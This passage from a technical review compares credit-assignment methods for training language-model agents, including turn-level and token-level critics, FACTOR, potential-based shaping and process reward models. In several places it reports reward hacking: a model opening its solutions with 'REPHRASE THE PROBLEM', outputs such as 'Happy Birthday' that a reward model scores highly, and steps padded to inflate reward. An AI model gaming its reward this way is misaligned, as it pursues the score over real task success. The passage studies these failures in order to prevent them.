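The last row of the table may be the most important. Turn-PPO estimates a turn's value before the model has generated any of its tokens, while SAO's final-token version does so after the critic has processed almost all of them. As written, SAO's formula sets a turn's credit to its reward plus the critic's prediction at the end of the *next* turn, minus the prediction at the end of the current one.

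Suppose that the shop in the running example always responds in the same way, and that an exact critic predicts 0.7 at the end of the search, 0.6 at the end of the turn that opens the weak listing, and 1 at the end of the order. With $\lambda = 0$, the credits are

$$0.6 - 0.7 = -0.1, \qquad 1 - 0.6 = +0.4, \qquad 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The search is blamed for the listing, the listing is credited for the order, and the order receives no credit. A higher $\lambda$ adds later prediction errors but can't restore a turn's own contribution, because the baseline already includes it. With an exact critic, the average credit for any turn would be zero, however good or bad the turn was.

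Real critics are inexact, and both turn-level versions still improved on the model's starting scores of 80.4% and 53.3%. The averaging version should also be less affected by this problem, yet it did worse, so the problem can't fully explain the results. But SAO's comparison provides little evidence about a turn-level critic that makes its prediction at the right moment.

Chen and colleagues provide a more direct comparison in their work on VETTA. They trained Turn-PPO alongside a token-level PPO that, like SAO, runs GAE across turns and skips the environment's text. The figures are success rates:

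| Task | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reward only for success | 35.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| Sokoban, with intermediate rewards | 29.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| ScienceWorld | 40.6% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

Turn-PPO was also stronger on ALFWorld, but token-level PPO was ahead on WebShop, where Turn-PPO had a small lead in Li and colleagues' experiments. Neither baseline had SAO's critic training, so these results favor turn-level credit over ordinary token-level PPO but don't show how a better-trained token-level critic would perform.

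### When errors inside a turn matter

Ren and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer turn-level predictions. If a critic makes a prediction before each token, and nothing is discounted, the TD errors within turn $k$ add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \delta_{k,j} = r_k + V(H_{k+1}) - V(H_k).$$

When the TD errors in a turn are added together, the value predictions inside the turn cancel. Only prediction errors at the turn boundaries can then make an advantage that GAE calculates from these sums wrong. Token-level GAE with $\lambda < 1$ gives the TD errors inside the turn different weights, so the predictions no longer cancel.

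These errors can even reverse an update. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a turn has four tokens, and the first is equally likely to be a good word or a bad one. The good word leads to a reward of 0.55 and the bad one to 0.45. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 at the start, but after the good word it wrongly predicts 0.35. The only nonzero TD errors are then $-0.15$ at the first token and $+0.20$ at the last. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the good word gets

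$$-0.15 + 0.8^3 \times 0.20 = -0.048,$$

so training makes it less likely. The turn-level advantage is $0.55 - 0.50 = +0.05$, which has the right sign.

The general bounds also favor turn-level credit. If the critic's errors are no larger at turn boundaries than inside turns, and both methods use the same decay factor below 1, the worst-case penalty for critic error is at least $\sqrt{L}$ times as large at the token level for turns of $L$ tokens, or about 22 times for 500 tokens. These bounds describe the worst case, and typical errors may be far smaller.

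The argument also no longer holds at $\lambda = 1$. In the four-token example, the good word would then get $-0.15 + 0.20 = +0.05$ at the token level too. Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for token-level PPO, so such errors can't explain Turn-PPO's lead in their experiments. Noise from later turns is the more likely reason. With SAO's length-scaled decay, errors inside a turn can distort a token's credit by at most about half the size of the largest error.

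The critic's predictions within a turn could also contain information that turn-level credit discards. In the search episodes that Ren and colleagues analyzed, most of the variance in predicted value lay between turns, but turn boundaries accounted for only 9.2% of the squared changes from one token to the next. The average jump at a boundary was larger than the average range of predictions within a turn in just 22.4% of the episodes. Much of the change in the critic's predictions happened while the model was writing, although some of it is surely noise.

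### A turn's credit plus token corrections

VETTA uses turn-level predictions to decide how much credit a turn gets, and token-level predictions to decide how the tokens differ. Its critic has one output for each. The advantage of token $j$ in turn $k$ is

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{i=1}^{L_k} A_{k,i}^{\text{tok}}\right).$$

The term in brackets averages zero over the turn, so the average credit per token is always $A_k^{\text{turn}}$. Without this centering, the token-level advantages would add a second estimate of how well the whole turn went. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much credit may differ between tokens.

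VETTA sets the token-level discount and decay to 1, so each token-level advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction before that token. Centering the advantages cancels the return, because it is the same throughout the turn. The bracketed term is therefore the average prediction in the turn minus the prediction before token $j$.

In the television example, an exact critic predicts 0 before "turn", 0 before "on" and 1 before "TV". The turn's advantage is +1, and the average prediction is 1/3. With $\alpha = 1$, the three words get +1.33, +1.33 and +0.33, so VETTA gives most of the credit to words that the model wrote while the result was still open. "Turn" gets as much as "on" in this episode, but its credit cancels out over many attempts because "turn off TV" is equally likely and fails. With $\alpha = 3$, the setting for WebShop, the credits are +2, +2 and −1. The average is still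 +1, but training discourages "TV", a harmless word in a successful turn.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of this formula on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All the runs in the table used the same small critic and token-level clipping:

| Credit given to the model | Values the critic learned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | Token | 44.8% |
| Turn-level | Turn | 68.0% |
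| Token-level | Both | 67.4% |
| Turn-level | Both | 59.8% |
| Sum without centering | Both | 55.0% |
| Sum with centering (VETTA) | Both | 72.8% |

Centering adds 17.8 points, a large gain from a single subtraction. The benefit of combining turn-level and token-level credit is less certain. VETTA scores 4.8 points higher than the best run with only one kind of credit, but just training the critic to predict a second kind of value raised the token-level result by 22.6 points and lowered the turn-level result by 8.2. Each trained model was evaluated only once, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

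The best $\alpha$ also depends heavily on the task. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8%, but reduced it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that each household action in ALFWorld already has a fairly clear result, whereas training on search queries benefits from distinguishing good words from bad ones. On WebShop, $\alpha = 1$ performed worse than turn-level credit alone, which reached 68.0%, so poorly scaled token corrections can reduce performance.

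Multiscale Policy Optimization (Ren et al.) uses the same centered formula but calculates the token term differently. It has a single critic and applies GAE only within the turn, with a decay of 0.95 per token, so later turns affect the token term only through the critic's next prediction. Its turn-level decay is 0.8.

The method also uses the ratio for the whole turn to correct for an outdated policy. Multiplying all the token terms by this shared ratio and differentiating it would make the centered corrections add up to zero, so the method holds the other tokens' ratios fixed when it calculates each token's gradient. Each token is then weighted by the whole turn's ratio but keeps its own credit.

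Ren and colleagues tested this on three sets of search questions with a 4-billion-parameter model. They also ran SAO and a version of their own method with turn-level credit alone:

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| Turn-level credit only | 41.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |
| SAO | 43.8% | 35.6% | 8.2% |
| Turn-level credit with token corrections | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% |

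In this comparison, turn-level credit outperforms ordinary token-level PPO, as Li and colleagues found, but does worse than SAO's token-level critic. This suggests that the quality of the critic's training and the choice of decay matter at least as much as the unit of credit. However, the gaps between the first three methods are small, and each comes from one training run.

The token corrections add more, raising scores by 6.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.3 on GAIA. As with VETTA, too much correction lowers performance, and doubling its strength reduced the BrowseComp-Plus score to 45.1%. Using token ratios instead of whole-turn ratios also lowered the full method's score, to 45.7%, which is still well above turn-level credit alone.

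### A critic with two layers

One of the main arguments for GRPO is that it avoids the computation a critic requires. VETTA reduces that computation by keeping only the first two of the pretrained model's 28 layers in its critic. The median time per training step for the critic's predictions and updates fell from 152 seconds to 20 on ALFWorld, and from 92 seconds to 8 on WebShop. The critic's share of total training time fell from about a quarter to 4%.

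The small critic also led to higher success rates than the full one on both tasks. This seems to conflict with HiPER's results on ALFWorld, where a smaller critic did worse. HiPER's critic had to estimate the value of subgoals, which may require a deeper understanding of the text. A two-layer critic may also be able to detect simple signs of progress, such as the type of page or the number of turns taken, and be less likely to memorize individual episodes. Chen and colleagues did not test these explanations, and their error bars reflect repeated evaluations of the same trained models, not repeated training.

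Sharing the two layers between the outputs worked better than training two separate critics. The shared version reached 93.6% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, while the separate critics reached 89.3% and 58.4%. Using a single output for both kinds of value gave 91.4% and 65.0%.

### Fixing a turn's credit before dividing it

VETTA's corrections can change the sign of a token's credit. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACTOR, a method that prevents this. FACTOR first sets each action's credit, then divides it among the action's tokens without changing its average or sign. Here, an action is the command that the environment executes, excluding the reasoning before it.

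The action credits are TD errors with adjusted endpoints. FACTOR replaces the first prediction with the baseline $b$ from the group of attempts and sets the last one to 0:

$$A_k = r_k + V_{k+1} - V_k, \qquad V_1 = b, \qquad V_{K+1} = 0.$$

The predictions in between cancel, so the credits add up to the total reward minus $b$, which is the advantage that the whole episode would otherwise get. An error in one of these predictions moves credit between neighboring actions but doesn't change the total. For example, if the critic predicted 0.5 instead of 0.7 after the search in the shopping episode, the credits would be +0.1, +0.1 and +0.4 instead of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4.

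To make the critic's predictions more accurate, FACTOR returns to two saved points in an episode, lets the model continue four times from each, and trains the critic on the results. When Ma and colleagues compared the resulting action credits with estimates from more extensive sampling, the signs agreed 84% of the time.

FACTOR computes the token weights in hindsight. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, is given the environment's response to the action and computes the probability it would have given each token. If the action has positive credit, tokens with a higher probability under the teacher than under the original model get more weight. If the credit is negative, tokens with a lower probability under the teacher get more weight. The weights are scaled so that they are never negative and always average 1.

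Suppose the agent used four tokens to open the weak listing, the turn's credit is −0.1, and the teacher is a third as likely to write the third token after seeing the result. If FACTOR mixes equal weights and hindsight weights half and half, the weights are 0.83, 0.83, 1.5 and 0.83. The third token gets −0.15 and the others get about −0.083 each, so the average is still −0.1.

SERL, the method that FACTOR builds on, also uses a hindsight teacher but doesn't make the weights average 1. If it relied fully on the teacher in this example, the weights would be 1, 1, 3 and 1, and the action as a whole would get 50% more blame. In practice, the distortion was usually smaller, with a median of 6.7%, but it exceeded 10% for 28% of actions. SERL also starts from the same episode-level advantage for every action.

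FACTOR then averages the loss within each action before averaging over actions, so that an action's length doesn't change its weight. Like other ways of dividing by length, this departs from the exact policy gradient, but it improved SERL by 1.3 points on ALFWorld, 1.4 on WebShop and 2.4 on ScienceWorld.

### What FACTOR's gains come from

Ma and colleagues gave SERL the same loss and training schedule as FACTOR, and averaged success rates over three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model:

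| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| SERL | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| SERL with more training | 90.4% | 80.6% | 45.3% |
| FACTOR with equal action credit | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| FACTOR with equal token weights | 92.2% | 80.8% | 46.8% |
| FACTOR with shuffled action credit | 90.8% | 82.5% | 44.9% |
| FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |

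FACTOR beat its matched baseline by 2.2, 2.4 and 4.2 points, and was ahead in all nine pairs of runs. It also improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all three tasks without new tuning. Because it makes extra attempts from saved points, it needs 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment and 25% more time. The version of SERL with more training used as much GPU time as FACTOR and still scored lower, but it had fewer interactions. The extra interactions are a drawback where they take a lot of time or money, and many real environments can't return to a saved point.

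Separate credit for each action contributes the most. Removing it lowers success by an average of 2.5 points, while removing the token weights lowers it by 1.2. The token weights did not help on ALFWorld. The comparison slightly favors action credit, which applied throughout training, whereas the token weights were active only from steps 11 to 49 of 150.

On WebShop, shuffling the action credits so that they went to the wrong actions worked as well as assigning them to the right ones, and better than equal credit. FACTOR's gain from action credit there therefore doesn't seem to come from identifying which action helped. On ScienceWorld, however, shuffling lowered performance by 4.0 points.

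The large gain on ScienceWorld may partly reflect how the experiment handled failures. Ma and colleagues used no group baseline for this task, so successful episodes had an advantage of 1 and failed episodes had an advantage of 0. Methods that give every action in an episode equal credit therefore learned nothing from the reward in failed episodes. FACTOR's action credits also add up to zero in a failed episode, but individual actions can still get positive or negative credit. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to the task's longer episodes. A run with an ordinary baseline would show how much of it comes from learning from failures.

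### More weight for action tokens

FACTOR changes the credit of action tokens only. The reasoning before each action still gets the advantage of the whole episode. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also treats reasoning and action tokens differently, but in a simpler way. Its method, ActFocus, leaves the advantages unchanged and reduces the weight of reasoning tokens in the loss.

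The motivation is that actions make up a small part of what agents write. In tests before training, they accounted for 2.6% to 15.3% of the tokens, so reasoning dominates an ordinary average over tokens. For Sokoban with a 3-billion-parameter model, the share was 3.9%, and giving reasoning tokens a weight of 0.1 would raise the actions' share of the total weight to about 29%.

He and colleagues also looked for the tokens that are most informative about the outcome. They measured the uncertainty of a frozen reference model at each token with a quantity called energy,

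$$E_t = -\log \sum_{v} \exp(f_{t,v}),$$

where $f_{t,v}$ is the model's raw score for token $v$. On Sokoban, average energy over action tokens was higher for prompts where some attempts succeeded and others failed, with a correlation of 0.54. Over reasoning tokens, the correlation was about zero. ActFocus therefore also gives more weight to action tokens with high energy.

With PPO and one setting for all tasks, this produced large gains:

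| Task and model size | Equal weights | ActFocus |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 26.2% | 37.5% |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice), 3B | 16.6% | 27.0% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, 1.5B | 81.2% | 95.7% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, 0.5B | 16.2% | 81.4% |
| WebShop, correct purchase, 3B | 22.7% | 36.7% |

About half of the WebShop gain came from reducing the weight of reasoning tokens, which alone raised success to 29.7%. The rest came from favoring high-energy tokens, and it depended on how strong the preference was. A moderately stronger preference gave 39.8% success, but doubling that preference reduced success to 25.4%. Other measures of uncertainty helped little or not at all.

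Reasoning can matter despite this correlation, because it largely determines which action the model writes. Averaging uncertainty over hundreds of tokens can easily hide the few where the model chose its plan. The best weight for reasoning was 0.1 on Sokoban but 0.3 on WebShop, where the agent has to compare products and rewrite its searches. When He and colleagues reduced the weight to zero there, training eventually collapsed. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters and, outside WebShop, wrote only a few hundred tokens per episode, so the best weights may be quite different for agents that reason at length.

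## What makes a reward for an intermediate step sound?

The methods described so far mostly divide up a reward that the task already provides. A designer can also add new rewards for intermediate steps, such as a correct line of algebra or a useful search. This changes the total reward that training maximizes, so the policy that earns the most may no longer be the best at the task.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a simplified version with numbers in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives -1, so the agent gains 1 on every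 round trip and can keep collecting reward without reaching the goal.

### Added rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

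to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the cyclist's potential rises by 3 with each move toward the goal, a move forward earns an extra 3 and a move back loses 3, so riding in circles gains nothing.

The proof takes one line. Over an episode with $T$ transitions, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

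because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. If the final potential is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't change where it starts. All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A bad potential can slow learning down, but it can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

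*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise, a shopping agent that reached a promising page and then bought the wrong bed could keep the bonus for reaching that page.

A critic's value estimate is a natural choice of potential. Using it turns the shopping episode's rewards into the TD errors calculated earlier. The closer the potential is to the true value, the sooner the agent receives the reward for a good step. Klassen points out that if the potential equals the best policy's exact values, the value of every state under the new rewards becomes zero, which makes learning easy.

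A critic changes during training, though. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, while *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes with the policy. The cancellation requires only that each term subtract the number the previous term added, which is the case if the critic stays frozen while it scores a batch of episodes.

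Other parts of the training algorithm can also break the guarantee. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards a tool call according to how it changes whether the model can answer correctly. This reward has the form the theorem requires, but TACO applies it to whole attempts and then normalizes it as GRPO does. The paper therefore presents the theorem as an argument for the design, not as a guarantee. *SHAPE* (2026) also starts from potential-based shaping but combines it with a length-dependent discount.

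Many hand-written bonuses don't have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, warns that a bonus on every step can favor longer episodes. A bonus that the agent can collect only once can't accumulate endlessly, but it can still change which episodes score highest.

### Chances of success make poor rewards

Many process reward models score a step by the chance of success after it. To train such a model without human labels, developers sample several continuations from each step and use the fraction that reach the right answer as an estimate of the step's action value, $Q$.

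The chance of success after a step is useful information but a poor reward. If every step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution gets a total of 9 and a two-step solution gets 1.8, so the model can raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. The advantage instead measures how much a step changes the chance of success. A useless step that leaves the chance at 0.9 gets 0, and a step that lowers it gets a negative reward.

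Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, saw a similar failure when they trained models on mathematics problems. They measured the chance that a second policy, which they call the prover, would solve the problem after each step, and added this $Q$-value to the ordinary credit for the outcome. In several training runs, the model learned to begin its solutions with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover could solve the problem as well after this line as before it, so the line earned a high score although it contributed nothing to the solution. In one example, the model then gave 104,005 instead of 12,650 as the number of four-person committees that a club of 25 can form.

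Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that using $Q$-values as step rewards can change which policy is best. In their two-step example, the agent first goes to state $b$ or state $c$, which earns nothing, and then chooses between two actions. The prover $\mu$ always goes to $b$ and always picks the worse final action, so its total reward is 0.

| Route | True reward | Sum of the prover's $Q$-values | Sum of the prover's advantages |
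|---|---|---|---|
| $b$, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| $b$, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| $c$, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| $c$, worse action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of $Q$-values goes to $c$ and loses a third of the achievable reward. The sum includes the reward expected from $c$ twice, once in the step that reaches $c$ and once in the action taken there. The advantages add up to the true reward on every route, even though they are computed from a bad policy.

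Jia and colleagues prove that this works for any prover. Without discounting, its advantage is

$$A^\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)\big],$$

which is the original reward plus the shaping term of Ng and colleagues, with the prover's value as the potential. A policy's expected sum of advantages is therefore its true expected reward minus the prover's, and that second number is the same for every policy.

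The result assumes that later advantages count toward the credit for earlier steps, as ordinary rewards do. Setlur and colleagues instead add only the current step's advantage to $Q^\pi(s,a)$, so a step's credit is $Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy in training. In the two-step example, under the best policy, $Q^\pi$ is 1 for going to $b$ and 2/3 for going to $c$, and the prover's advantages are 0 and 1/2. If $\alpha$ is greater than 2/3, $c$ gets more credit than $b$ and training moves away from the best policy. With this kind of credit, the choice of prover affects both which policy training reaches and how quickly it gets there.

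Errors in a learned advantage also add up. Suppose its root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon$, and training finds the best policy for this imperfect reward. By the theorem, the loss in true reward is then at most $2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C \ge 1$ measures how well the data behind the error estimate cover what any policy might do. With 20 steps, perfect coverage and an error of only 0.01, the bound is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, but the bound grows with $H$, so the guarantee is weak for long episodes.

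### Turning outcomes into step rewards

Jia and colleagues also examine whether recorded step rewards make learning fundamentally easier than recorded outcomes. Given $n$ recorded episodes, each with only a total reward, their procedure uses half to fit a function $\hat r(s,a)$ whose values over an episode's steps add up to that episode's total. The function then labels every step in the other half, and any offline algorithm that needs step rewards can learn from these labels.

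With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the predicted total reward of any policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did. For the same accuracy and coverage, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many episodes. That is expensive but far better than exponential growth.

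The theorem is surprising because $C(\pi)$ compares single steps instead of whole episodes. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the actions don't affect which state comes next. The recorded policy chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. The ratio is 2 for a single step but $2^{20}$, or about a million, for a whole episode.

Wrong labels can cancel in the recorded episodes but not in new ones. For example, one step's label might be 0.5 too high and another's 0.5 too low. The proof limits this by relying on many episodes passing through the same state. If the errors before that state varied a lot, the errors after it couldn't cancel all of them, and the fitted totals would be visibly wrong.

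Language models usually lack these shared states because their state is the entire text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so covering the final state means covering the whole episode. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their results to token-level preference training. If a new policy makes each token of a particular 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the ratio for that response is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. The theorem is more useful where different histories lead to the same state, as in robotics.

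It also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data cover every policy the algorithm might choose. A more cautious version of the algorithm needs the data to cover only the best policy. Both versions learn from fixed data, and Jia and colleagues leave training on new episodes to future work. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies that setting and finds that step rewards and outcome rewards are almost equivalent there too when coverage is good. But it constructs a class of problems where the number of episodes needed grows roughly as the square of the problem's dimension when the agent learns from step rewards, and exponentially when it learns from outcomes alone.

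Even where the conversion works, it doesn't show which step deserves the credit. The theorem limits the error in a policy's total reward, and many ways of dividing the reward among the steps can give the same total. For example, when the task rewards only a correct final answer, putting the whole reward on the last step is a valid conversion.

### Whose progress should count?

If any policy's advantages can serve as rewards, the prover should be the policy whose advantages most help the model learn. Setlur and colleagues point out that the policy gradient already uses the model's own advantages, so adding them again only makes the same update larger. A prover that almost never succeeds doesn't help either, because its chance of success stays near zero whatever the step. A very strong prover can recover from almost any mistake, so its chance of success stays high whether the step is good or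 bad.

They therefore suggest a "best-of-$K$" prover, which completes the solution $K$ times and succeeds if any attempt is correct. If the model succeeds with probability $Q$ after a step, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 20% chance of success and another leaves it with 40%:

| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
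|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Best of 32 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

A best-of-4 prover magnifies differences between steps where the model rarely succeeds and shrinks them where it usually succeeds. This shifts the training signal toward hard problems.

Setlur and colleagues also present a theorem in which a prover guarantees improvement if its advantages vary widely across the model's steps and don't conflict too much with the model's own. The proof reverses a sign, and the guarantee fails in a simple case. If all of the model's possible steps currently lead to the same chance of success, changing their probabilities can't improve the result in a single update, however much the prover's advantages vary. To first order, the correct improvement is proportional to

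$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A^\pi)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^\mu A^\pi\big],$$

so the prover helps immediately only to the extent that it agrees with the model about which steps are better. It could still help over several updates, by steering the model toward partial solutions that it later learns to finish.

The experiments are better evidence. Setlur and colleagues trained a verifier to predict the prover's advantages, then used it to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark. Accuracy rose by 11 and 15 points respectively, over 7 points more than with outcome rewards alone. Training with the verifier also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes, even though the policies being trained surpassed it within a few updates.

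Step rewards also kept the solutions more diverse. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The version trained with step rewards stayed over 7 points ahead of it at every number of attempts up to 128. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to outcome-only training discouraging steps that make progress when they appear in failed solutions. These results are from 2024 and were obtained on small models.

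### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep raw step scores but change how they combine. Their process reward model learned from human judgments of whether each step is correct, so its scores don't measure progress. Adding them up lets several good steps outweigh a fatal mistake. The proposed method, PURE, gives a solution the score of its worst step. If that is step $w$ of $n$, the return from step $t$ is

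$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w,\\ 0 & t > w.\end{cases}$$

Suppose four steps score +0.8, +0.7, −0.6 and +0.2:

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| 3 (the mistake) | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Before a baseline is subtracted, summing the step rewards reinforces the opening steps of a wrong solution, while taking their minimum discourages every step up to the mistake. Taking the minimum also removes the reward for padding, because an extra step can't raise the minimum.

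PURE approximates this by multiplying each score $r_i$ by a weight proportional to $\exp(-r_i/T)$. With a temperature $T$ of 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. The rest of the training code can then add up the weighted scores as usual.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With ordinary sums, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. The summed scores favored general planning over the riskier work of solving, so the model learned to plan without ever producing a solution. With the minimum, step rewards alone did about as well as outcome rewards, and the runs that used step rewards needed only about 30% of the training steps to match the outcome-only accuracy on one benchmark. The figures below are average accuracies on five benchmarks. The last column combines step rewards on all problems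 with outcome rewards on a tenth of them:

| Model | Before training | Outcome only | Steps only, minimum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The 5-point gain from combining both rewards on the second model comes almost entirely from one small competition set, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which favors lucky results and hides what happened later. Training on step rewards alone eventually failed in every experiment, at step 270 in the run they describe. The model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the reward model gave these outputs high scores because it could not detect that no solution would follow.

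The minimum also lacks a guarantee like the one for potential-based rewards. It can penalize a solution in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, even if the final answer is right. Cheng and colleagues blame the collapse on summation, but they summed scores for correctness. Summing changes in the chance of success might have been as stable as taking the minimum, but their comparison didn't include it.

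### Can a step's effect be measured?

All of these rewards rely on an estimate of how much a step contributed. Zhang defines this contribution as the difference in final reward between two copies of a run that start just before the step, one taking the actual step and the other an alternative. His first proposition is that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect if both copies start from exactly the same state and then follow the same rules. These rules include the policy that finishes the task, the time limit and the way of checking the result.

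The answer depends on those choices. Opening the weak listing lowers the shopping agent's chance of success by 0.1 compared with its usual choice, but the difference would change if the comparison were with the best listing. A stronger policy might recover from the weak listing, in which case opening it would have no effect. The same issue arises with Setlur and colleagues' provers.

Even with a perfect reset, measuring the effect takes many attempts. If the true chances of success are 0.6 and 0.7 and the two copies are otherwise independent, it takes about 180 pairs to reduce the standard error to 0.05, half the difference between the two chances. A perfect reset is also hard to achieve. Feeding the same text back into a model, as VinePPO does to estimate values, may not reproduce the model's exact internal state, and it does not restore a website or database. Zhang recommends first running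 supposedly identical copies to see how much their results differ.

His second proposition shows what can go wrong without a reset. Suppose an agent chooses between two shops and sees an image that the text log leaves out. The image shows a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, and the agent always chooses the shop with that number. It always succeeds. Two quite different worlds would produce exactly this log:

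| Image | Shop chosen | Reward | Reward at the other shop, world A | Reward at the other shop, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, shop 1 always works and shop 0 works half the time, so choosing shop 1 over shop 0 raises the average reward by 1/2. In world B, the shops are reversed, so the same choice lowers it by 1/2. The log contains no evidence about the rewards in the last two columns, so we can't tell from any amount of logged text even whether choosing shop 1 raises or lowers the average reward.

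The example depends on the hidden image influencing the choice. In ordinary training on fresh episodes, the model samples each action with probabilities that depend only on its input. If the log contains that entire input, hidden facts about the website can influence the choice only through what was logged, and comparing the outcomes of different actions gives the right answer on average. The problem is most serious for logs from people or other agents, and for logs that leave out images, memory or retrieved documents.

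In fresh episodes, however, a long history almost never occurs twice, so each exact state usually has only one outcome. Training then has to rely on resets or on a model, such as a critic, that generalizes from similar states. Zhang classifies scores from critics, process reward models and language-model judges as predictions, not measured effects, unless someone has checked them against actual continuations. The comparison of FACTOR's action credits with more extensive sampling is one such check.

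## How can a critic choose what the model trains on?

A trainer can use a critic's initial estimate of success to pick tasks, as well as using it as a baseline for credit. This helps because the model learns little from tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

GRPO shows why, because it learns nothing from a prompt when all the attempts earn the same reward. When each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

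$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that eight attempts all agree |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% |

At the shopping agent's 40% success rate, only 1.7% of groups would provide no training signal. At a success rate of 5%, two thirds of groups provide none, although generating them takes as much compute as generating useful ones. Doubling the group size to 16 attempts still leaves 44% of groups without a signal.

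Training with a critic doesn't require groups, but the model still learns less from tasks that are very easy or very hard. If the baseline equals the task's success rate $p$, the average squared credit for an attempt is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a task with a 50% success rate and about 0.05 for one with a 5% success rate.

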